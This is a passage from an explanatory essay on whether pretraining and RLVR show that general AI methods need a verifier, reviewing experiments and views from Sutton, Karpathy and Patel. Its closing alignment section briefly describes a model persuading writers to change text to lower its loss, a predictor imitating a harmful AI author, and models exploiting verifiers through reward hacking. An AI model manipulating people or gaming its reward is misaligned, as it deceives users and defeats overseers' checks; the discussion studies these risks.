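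The designer learns from 1,024 problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. Let g_pre be the gradient that the main model would follow on a batch of text with the designer's targets, and g_down the gradient of its loss on some of the maths problems. After a small step of size η on the text, the loss on the problems is approximately

L_down(θ − η·g_pre) ≈ L_down(θ) − η·(g_down · g_pre)

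Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the dot between the gradients means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters and g_down is (1, 2). A target that gives a g_pre of (2, 1) has a dot product of 4, so with a step size of 0.01 the loss on the problems should fall by about 0.04. A target that gives (2, −1) has a dot product of 0 and should leave that loss unchanged. Training pushes the designer towards targets with a large dot product. The approximation covers a single small step, and Ke and Fanti make no claim about a whole run.

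The main model trains on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked solutions, and never on the maths problems. The baseline trains on the same text for the same amount of time, but with ordinary targets.

| Model | GSM8K, ordinary targets | GSM8K, designed targets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (one run) | 22.20 | 29.60 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 19.15 | 22.67 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 56.48 | 58.98 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 65.26 | 66.17 |

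The largest gain comes from a single run. The paper calls it a GSM8K result in the abstract and text, but the results table labels that row MATH, which is a different benchmark. Among the Qwen1.5 models, the gain shrinks to less than one point as the models get larger.

Ke and Fanti used the 4-billion-parameter model to test whether the maths feedback mattered. Replacing g_down with random numbers gave 54.31, and spreading probability evenly over the alternatives gave 54.58, both worse than ordinary training. Using the model's own probabilities as targets, which requires no feedback, gave 57.61 and produced almost half of the improvement. After they removed training text that closely resembled the test problems, the advantage fell from 2.5 points to 0.8 (56.7 against 57.5), which is less than the typical variation between runs in the main comparison. The method also lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter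 model's MMLU score from 38.08 to 35.01, though larger models' scores hardly changed.

*Pre-training isn't bitter enough* (Ke and Fanti, 2026) argues that ordinary pretraining only partly follows the bitter lesson, because people still decide by hand what the model should predict. Its method automates some of that decision but needs problems with known answers. The results show that a verifier can steer pretraining a little, and the small effect suggests that pretraining was already getting most of its results without one.

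### A judge inside pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Meta, puts a verifier into pretraining more directly. The model being trained reads the beginning of a document and writes the next 128 tokens. Another language model, already trained, compares these attempts with the original continuation and a rewritten version, and training favours the candidate it judges best. Early on, the new model's attempts are poor, so it learns mainly from the original and the rewrite. Later, its own attempts begin to rank highest.

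This judge scores what the model writes, which the next-token loss does not do. Compared with standard pretraining, continued training of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this method produced relative gains of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety, and the model's text won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons. A model trained from scratch also improved, with a relative gain of 14.4% in safety.

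The judge's standards come partly from the corpus. To train one version of the judge, Tan and colleagues used a larger model to make real continuations worse, then rewarded the judge for preferring the originals. For safety, they treated the larger model's label as correct if it gave the same label eight times out of eight. For factuality, they instructed the judge to assume that the human continuation is accurate. The judge is also a product of next-token pretraining, so the method can improve the next model, but we can't use it to explain how the first good one came about.

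### How RLVR selects among a model's answers

After pretraining, a verifier can work on the model's own answers. GRPO, described earlier, favours answers that score above their group's average. How strongly it does so depends on the advantage:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. But Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups. This is why RLVR needs the coverage discussed earlier.

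Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, worked out a case in which both stages are necessary. The task is to multiply a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. A share p of the training examples are long, with every intermediate product written out, and the rest give only the answer. Learning to predict the answer in one step is extremely hard for a neural network, but learning each intermediate product is easy.

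Suppose long, correct solutions make up 25% of the training examples. After pretraining, the model writes a long, correct solution 25% of the time, because log loss rewards it for matching the frequencies in the text. Otherwise it guesses the answer and is right half the time. If it always takes the most probable token, it does no better than chance. Its first token is usually the first number in the list, because all the long solutions begin with that number and half of the guesses happen to match it. The most probable next step is then to stop, because 60% of the outputs that begin this way are guesses. The model writes long solutions under this rule only when they make up more than a third of the training examples.

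Now a program checks the model's samples and keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those with the ordinary next-token loss. All the long solutions pass but only half of the guesses do, so the share of long solutions rises from 25% to 40%. This is above one third, so the model that was guessing now answers every problem correctly. Each round doubles the odds of a long solution, so six rounds would raise a starting share of 1% above one third.

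Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model and observe the same pattern in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. On lists of 50 numbers, next-token training alone still failed after about ten million examples, but a small amount of reinforcement learning afterwards solved the task. Reinforcement learning also raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from almost zero to 100% when the model always chose the most probable token. But with seven-digit numbers, when only 10% of the examples were long, pretraining failed to learn the long method in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no instances of it to select.

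In this account, the checker contributes only a yes or no per answer, and the method comes entirely from text. This follows from Tsilivis and colleagues' explicit assumption that the corpus already contains correct, detailed solutions, even if they are rare. Log loss makes this assumption useful because it trains the model to produce the rare solutions about as often as they appear in the corpus, whereas a reward for plain matches would tend to lose them.

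### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model to do anything it could not already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

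The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them on every maths benchmark. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent and narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions did extend that range.

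Several later results are consistent with at least the first part. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the effect of short training to formatting and similar habits, but finds that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

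Cai and colleagues defend a more optimistic view. They cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve, and other work that found benefits when the measure covered the reasoning as well as the answer. In their own experiments on five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, while a modified version raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. In each of the modified version's three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what the model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RLVR. This shows that training can extend what a model can solve, but the new solutions came from the teacher's text. The checker could reinforce them only after the model had begun to imitate them, which fits what Yue and colleagues found about learning from a stronger model.

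RLVR does more than raise the probability of a model's most likely answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RLVR version on 120 AIME problems, then changed how the base model generated its answers.

| How the answers were generated | Solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, sampling that favours solutions it finds probable | 9.84% |
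| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same opening, base model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differ | 14.74% |
| RLVR model's top token wherever the top choices differ, base model elsewhere | 18.44% |
| RLVR model | 19.32% |

The two models' first choices differed at only about 4% of positions. A mixed method, which used the RLVR model's choice at those positions and the base model's everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the RLVR model's advantage. Favouring solutions to which the base model gave high probability gained nothing on these problems, although it helped slightly on an easier benchmark. So most of the skill was already there after pretraining, but the base model's probabilities did not show which choices led to right answers. The answer key supplied that information during RLVR. The mixed method solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts,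 compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model, so Zhang and colleagues confirm that RLVR reduces variety somewhat.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a test with 256 attempts will almost always record a failure, so any method that makes the solution common will seem to have created it. But a solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it, and for that person, a model that gives the answer the first time has gained something real. Most of these experiments also used small models and fairly short training, so they can't show what happens in the largest training runs.

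Even where RLVR succeeds, the check covers only what the program tests. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers did not ensure that a reader could verify the reasoning or that the answer depended on it.

### What Go had that language lacks

The hope that RLVR would go far beyond human text comes largely from games. The first AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, learned to predict the moves in human expert games, which is much like pretraining. It then improved by playing against itself, with the rules determining the winner. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random play instead of human games and became stronger still, so in Go the verifier made human data unnecessary. Yue and colleagues point to Go and Atari games as cases where reinforcement learning discovers new strategies, and say that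 current RLVR has not matched them.

Self-play always provides a training signal, because one of the two copies of the program wins however badly they play, and the opponent improves as the program does. By contrast, a language model that starts from random text would fail every maths problem in every group, and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. A Go player also chooses among at most 361 points, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Cai and colleagues also had to adjust the difficulty of their problems deliberately, which self-play does automatically.

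Many fields also have nothing like the rules of Go to determine, for example, whether an explanation is clear or a contract is fair. *SARL* (2026) describes RLVR's dependence on objective answers and automatic verifiers as a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous.

Finally, the rules of Go contain everything a player needs to discover, but language is about a world outside the text. A program could practise with words forever without learning what people call the capital of Australia. For most of what language models do, human text therefore supplies information that practice alone could not. Formal mathematics comes closest to an exception because it has proof checkers. But a random string of symbols almost never proves anything, so a system needs another source of promising attempts before the checker can help.

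## Whether pretraining supports or undercuts the verifier claim

The verifier precondition is the claim that general methods won where a program could check success, and that they need such a check to win. Pretraining ought to be a good test of this claim, since it has used far more computation than any of the four cases in *The Bitter Lesson*. From the same facts, people can conclude that pretraining confirms the precondition, refutes it, is a poor test of it, or provides the starting point verifiers need. Few of the researchers involved discuss the precondition in these terms, so matching them to these conclusions requires some inference.

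### If the loss is a verifier

The argument that pretraining supports the precondition has three premises:

1. Any automatic procedure that measures success at a task is a verifier.
2. The next-token loss automatically measures success at predicting text.
3. Pretraining is a general method that succeeded by using more computation.

If all three are true, pretraining is one more case of a general method succeeding where its output could be checked. Dong and colleagues come close to this view when they call a reward for matching the corpus "verifiable". So does the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), where he treats correctly predicting the next token as earning a reward. But Patel agrees with critics that the recorded token is only what a person was likely to write, not ground truth.

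In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, argued that people must decide which synthetic data is good, meaning data that a program generates. The host, Sonya Huang, asked whether her loss curve could decide that instead. Javed replied by asking who would generate the data if all the engineers went on vacation. That is a fair question about who proposes the datasets, but it doesn't answer Huang's question about who judges them. A program can rank two datasets by the losses of the models trained on them, without anyone reading either one. A person must still choose the validation text used to measure those losses, and Lourie and colleagues found that a different choice can change which dataset looks better.

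A more serious objection is that the first premise makes the precondition trivial. Nearly every neural network learns by reducing a loss that a program computes. Even the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s learned to predict the next word of recorded text, and they led to nothing like ChatGPT. Those models don't contradict the precondition, which claims only that a check is necessary. But a claim of necessity should rule something out, and if every training loss is a verifier, no system that learns by reducing a loss could be a counterexample.

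A defender of the verifier claim can answer that it still rules out hand-entered knowledge. CYC, Lenat's database of general knowledge, has no score that improves when an editor enters that birds have wings or worsens when the editor enters that they have wheels. People have to spend time writing every entry and finding every mistake. The next-token loss is automatic, takes almost no resources per judgement and covers far more text than any team could label. Researchers spent decades on projects like CYC, so a claim that rules out such projects has some content.

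This answer preserves the precondition but reduces it mostly to the contrast between learning and hand-built knowledge, which *The Bitter Lesson* already drew without mentioning verifiers. It also reverses the advice people take from the precondition. Breunig warns businesses that computation may not help them if they can't define their objectives. But businesses have plenty of contracts, emails and reports, and a program can compute the next-token loss on all of them. If that loss counts as the necessary check, every field with enough text has one, and the warning no longer applies.

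Defenders could instead limit the claim to forecasting, which the loss does verify. But to explain why the models also became good at answering questions, they would then need a fourth premise, that good forecasters of human text are usually good at answering questions. The evidence mostly supports this premise, but the precondition gives no reason to expect it.

### If the loss is not a verifier

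One can argue the opposite by defining a verifier more strictly, as something that evaluates what a system produces. Pretraining never evaluates anything the model writes, yet it gave models broad abilities. On this definition, a general method succeeded without a verifier, so a verifier is not a precondition.

Sutton would accept the first two steps, and he accepts more of the third than one might expect from a prominent critic of language models. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said he was surprised by how effective neural networks were at language tasks, because language had seemed different. He counted this, along with AlphaZero, among the successes of simple general principles. He denies that these systems understand the world or can lead to human-level intelligence, but that is a higher standard than the precondition requires, and none of his four original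 cases met it either.

The usual defence of the precondition is that the checks happened outside pretraining. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that people do a lot of post-training on a language model to make sure its knowledge is correct, and then freeze it. He considers this a defect, the same one he found in CYC in 2001, because people still have to maintain what the system knows. But someone defending the precondition can use the same observation to argue that pretraining never worked on its own.

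Whether evidence could refute this defence depends on how precisely its defenders say where the checks took place.

| Where the checks took place | What we should then see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Models trained on unfiltered text stay worse at every size | Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did better on unfiltered text |
| Post-training | Base models cannot solve the problems that RLVR models solve | Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up when given many attempts |
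| The authors' own work | Models trained on unchecked writing do worse than models trained on checked writing of the same kind | No direct test |

The results mostly go against the predictions of the first two versions of the claim. Neither result is decisive, because Mohri and colleagues measured loss on text that people had selected, and 200 attempts from a base model are of little use without a way to pick the right one. But a check that helps people find a good answer after the model has written it did not give the model the ability to write it.

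Researchers could test the third version by collecting programs that passed their tests and earlier, failing drafts by the same programmers. They could match the two sets for length, subject and style, train a model on each, and count how often each model writes working code. If the two models did equally well, the programmers' testing could not explain much of the models' ability to write working code. The model trained on failed drafts would probably do worse, but it is hard to guess by how much, because random errors did less harm than consistent ones in Krestnikov's experiments, and unchecked drafts contain both.

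A defender could also fall back on the claim that all human writing has some check behind it, since writers learned to speak by being misunderstood and learned about the world through direct experience. This is probably true, but it would make the defence as empty as calling every loss a verifier, because no human text could count as unchecked and no experiment on human text could test the defence.

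Even if authors' checks turned out to matter a great deal, they would not support the precondition in its original form, which was supposed to explain why more computation kept helping. A Go program that plays twice as many games gets twice as many results determined by the rules, but doubling the computation for pretraining does not retest a function that a programmer tested in 2015. A fixed stock of old checks can explain at most why the text was worth imitating.

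Pretraining does not refute a weaker version of the precondition, that general methods need a verifier to go well beyond what people already know how to do. Even the chess models that outplayed the people in their training data did so by averaging out human blunders.

### If pretraining is a poor test case

Sutton himself holds that pretraining relies on human knowledge and may therefore be the kind of method that, under the bitter lesson, general methods eventually outperform. If so, it would be strange to use pretraining as evidence about what general methods need to succeed.

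Sutton told Patel that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but lack one themselves. He said they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objected that a model will make a prediction if you ask it how a user will respond. Sutton replied that this is not a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if the user responds differently. Patel asked whether next-token prediction isn't a prediction followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, something the model ought to say, and not the world's response to that action.

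Both men are right about different stages. In pretraining, the recorded token is an observation. The model predicts the next token, the program compares the prediction with the recorded one, and the parameters change. In deployment, the token the model produces is an action, and the parameters stay fixed. Sutton's objection is strong against current chatbots, which do not update their parameters from conversations, but it overlooks part of what the loss does in pretraining. The line between what people say and what happens is also less sharp than he suggests, because a corpus includes tide tables, laboratory notes and logs of program output. The best way to predict the next figure in a tide table is to know something about tides. The table could still be wrong or invented, however, and the model cannot check it against the actual tides.

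Sutton also denied that language models have a goal. When Patel suggested next-token prediction, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Predicting tokens correctly doesn't influence which tokens arrive. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and a model in a conversation gets no feedback about what would have been right. This comes close to denying that the loss is a verifier. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof and can compute the consequences of its steps. He considered the physical world different because a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

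He was less certain about the bitter lesson itself. He called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of it, since they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He then said, "In some ways it's a classic case of the bitter lesson," by which he meant nearly the opposite of an endorsement. Adding human knowledge improves the models and feels good, as it did in the older cases, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them later. Language models would then be in the same position as the hand-built chess programs. He left open whether they will reach the limits of their data before something else replaces them.

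His statements in 2026 are similar. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he still wants to see whether another approach will supersede language models. He said in the lecture that an intelligent agent must be able to tell that it is doing well, which is close to the Verification Principle he had proposed 25 years earlier. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are a positive example because they allowed enormous scaling by taking in the internet, and a negative one because the internet is finite and much smaller than the world. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he argued in June that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs.

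Sutton's argument depends on an undated forecast that another method will replace pretraining. That method does not yet exist at scale. His proposed architecture, OaK, is meant to let an agent set its own subproblems and keep learning while it operates. In the same lecture, he acknowledged that he could not show large examples of OaK because reliable continual learning is still missing. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things one at a time. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved, but he also has a company built on the idea.

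The meaning of "human knowledge" is also unclear. In her essay for ICLR Blogposts, Anna Rogers distinguishes two readings of Sutton's lesson. The "soft" reading is that methods based on computation have historically beaten those based on human knowledge, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. In her slides, she also asks whose knowledge is at issue. Sutton's 2019 essay criticised researchers who built in their own understanding of chess or speech. Pretraining needs almost none of that, so it is an excellent example of the lesson if the lesson concerns designers' knowledge. It looks like a poor example if knowledge from anyone counts, but so do the speech recognisers that learned from human transcripts and the image classifiers that learned from human labels, both of which Sutton counted as successes.

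Text supplies most of a language model's knowledge, while labels supply only the names an image classifier gives to pictures. This is a difference of degree, which makes pretraining a less pure case than Go but no worse a case than vision.

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) responds to the interview as someone who works on language models. He says developers routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits from added computation for free, and had assumed that their own systems were. He thinks Sutton's criticism has merit. People write the pretraining text, curate the data for later training and tune the mixture of reinforcement-learning environments, so nobody has a single clean algorithm to switch on and leave to learn from the world.

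But Karpathy doubts that such an algorithm exists, because he finds neither of the usual examples convincing. AlphaZero learned Go from scratch, but Go is a simple, closed environment that he considers essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe. Animals seem to learn from experience, but they inherit much of their ability through evolution. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, and Karpathy sees no way it could have learned that by moving its muscles at random. Developers cannot repeat evolution, but they can train on huge numbers of internet documents, so he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He still thinks the bitter lesson is correct, but he sees it as an ideal to pursue and not necessarily to reach, and he holds this view with "double digit percent uncertainty". He concludes that language models perhaps follow the bitter lesson in practice, compared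 with what came before, though not in the ideal sense.

If pretraining isn't a proper case of the bitter lesson, as Sutton holds, then its success without a verifier doesn't refute the claim that the bitter lesson depends on one. Excluding pretraining doesn't support the claim either, because it leaves only the four older cases, which cannot test it.

### If pretraining gives verifiers a place to start

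Patel and Karpathy treat pretraining as preparation for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can use a verifier only if some attempts succeed, and random text almost never does. Pretraining makes successes common enough to find and reinforce. On this view, the verifier claim is partly right, because verifiers matter after pretraining, but something other than a verifier has to make the model good enough for them to help.

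Karpathy described an attempt to skip pretraining in his October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*. At OpenAI he worked on Universe, a project to train agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. An agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it would use enormous amounts of computation and learn nothing. He now thinks the project came far too early. Developers today train agents for the same kind of work, but they start from a language model. Hardware, networks and training methods also improved in the meantime, so this is not a controlled comparison, but his explanation agrees with Tsilivis and colleagues' controlled experiments on rare correct solutions.

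Outcome-based reinforcement learning is hard to start because a pass-or-fail verdict carries little information when the model rarely passes. Patel points out that this kind of training gives a model only about a bit per episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. The verdict carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1% it carries an average of 0.08 bits, and at a pass rate near zero it carries almost none. By comparison, a loss of about 2 nats, as in the fitted formula for Chinchilla, is nearly 3 bits at every token. Most of that is unpredictable variation in what people write, so the comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, but the remaining signal is still much richer and is available from the first step.

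In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not different in kind. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a one-token episode, in which the model receives reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token. The earlier derivation showed that the updates do match, but the implied reward does not behave as he describes. His argument doesn't depend on this equivalence, though, because he says what matters is whether imitation can help a model learn from ground truth later. He thinks it obviously can, because developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they could not have done so from scratch.

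Patel also compares pretraining data to fossil fuel, a comparison he credits to "Ilya". Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation needed them to get from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. Similarly, AlphaGo started from human games and was still superhuman, though AlphaZero, which used none, was better. Patel expects a method that needs no human data to win eventually, but he denies that the first human-level AI has to use it.

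Patel's comparison with fossil fuels supports less than he wants. It shows that a limited resource can be a useful step, but not what pretraining will lead to. We know that fossil fuels led to solar panels because it happened, but people still dispute whether pretrained models will lead to systems that learn from experience.

In the interview with Patel, Sutton had already rejected the idea of a starting point for two reasons. The first was that prior knowledge has to be about something. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a hint about the right action can be good or bad. He argued that nothing defines the right thing to say in a language model, so there is nothing for a hint to be about.

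Sutton's objection is persuasive about pretraining alone, but less so once a developer adds a checker afterwards, such as an answer key. The key then defines the right answer, and the base model's probabilities can serve as a more or less accurate guess about which answers will pass, even though nobody had chosen the key when the model was trained. The objection remains persuasive in fields that never get a checker.

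His second argument was historical. He said that it has always been possible to start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning are not opposed in principle and ought to be friends, but have been enemies in practice. This claim about researchers' habits may well be right, but AlphaGo fits it poorly, because its developers started from human games and still went on to build AlphaZero.

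Javed was more accommodating than Sutton in the same conversation. He said developers can do as much pretraining as they like, and that the big disagreement is over not letting the models learn afterwards. He doubts that Oak Lab's algorithms could be used to update an existing model, because they also learn how to learn and would have to be used from the start. That would still leave room for a foundation model trained on text, so the two camps disagree less than they seemed to in the September interview.

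Patel himself sees a limit to the verifiers used after pretraining. In the same reply to Sutton, he describes RLVR environments as playgrounds that people furnish to teach particular skills. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or use Excel. He argues that if a humanlike learner is close, all this training on verifiable outcomes is pointless, because such a learner would pick up these skills on the job. People still have to build each kind of checker, even if it can then judge a million answers without help. The precondition was meant to remove the bottleneck of human effort, but that bottleneck has partly moved from writing down knowledge to writing tests.

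### What this means for choosing objectives

The dispute also matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If the precondition were strictly true, systems would become very capable only at tasks for which somebody had already written down what success means. That would be somewhat reassuring because, even if the description were wrong, people could inspect it before training.

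Pretraining shows that an objective can be simple to write down and train broad abilities without describing what anyone wants from the system. The next-token prediction loss fits on one line, and minimizing it has trained models to write legal arguments, sales pitches and malicious code, although nobody specified what a good one looks like. But the loss rewards a model for matching the probabilities with which people would have written each possible continuation, while people who use a chatbot want true and useful answers.

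*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that the simplicity of prediction as a training goal is an advantage, because a system may be more likely to end up pursuing a simple goal than a complicated one. Developers could then get useful work from a predictor by giving it a context in which the likely continuation is useful. But if the most likely author of the requested text is another AI system with harmful aims, an accurate predictor will write what that system would write. The loss would not reveal the danger, because it measures only how well the model predicts text.

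Sutton's remark that predicting tokens doesn't influence them points to a safety property of ordinary pretraining. The corpus is already written, so a model can lower its loss only by forecasting better. That is no longer true if the model's outputs affect the text developers later score it on. Suppose again that 70% of writers name Canberra and 30% name Sydney. The best possible forecast has an expected loss of 0.611 nats. If a model could persuade every writer to name Sydney, the loss could fall to zero. The confidence rewards discussed earlier had a similar flaw, because a model could raise its score by writing predictable text.

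Replacing prediction with a verifier changes the errors a model makes but doesn't eliminate them. A model that imitates people will repeat their common mistakes and invent details where it lacks facts. A model trained hard against a verifier will learn to produce outputs that the verifier scores too highly, as in the reward-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. These errors are harder to anticipate because people may never have made them.

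Learning from experience doesn't settle what the objective should be either. When Patel asked what reward a general agent would have, Sutton said it was arbitrary: winning for a chess player, perhaps nuts for a squirrel, and in general some added reward for understanding the environment better. That is a reasonable answer for a research programme about how minds learn. But the agents he wants to build would act in the world and keep changing their behaviour to get more reward, so an error in the reward would affect what they do for as long as they run. Sutton's approach requires someone to choose the reward at the beginning, whereas a pretrained model can become capable before anyone has specified a goal for it.
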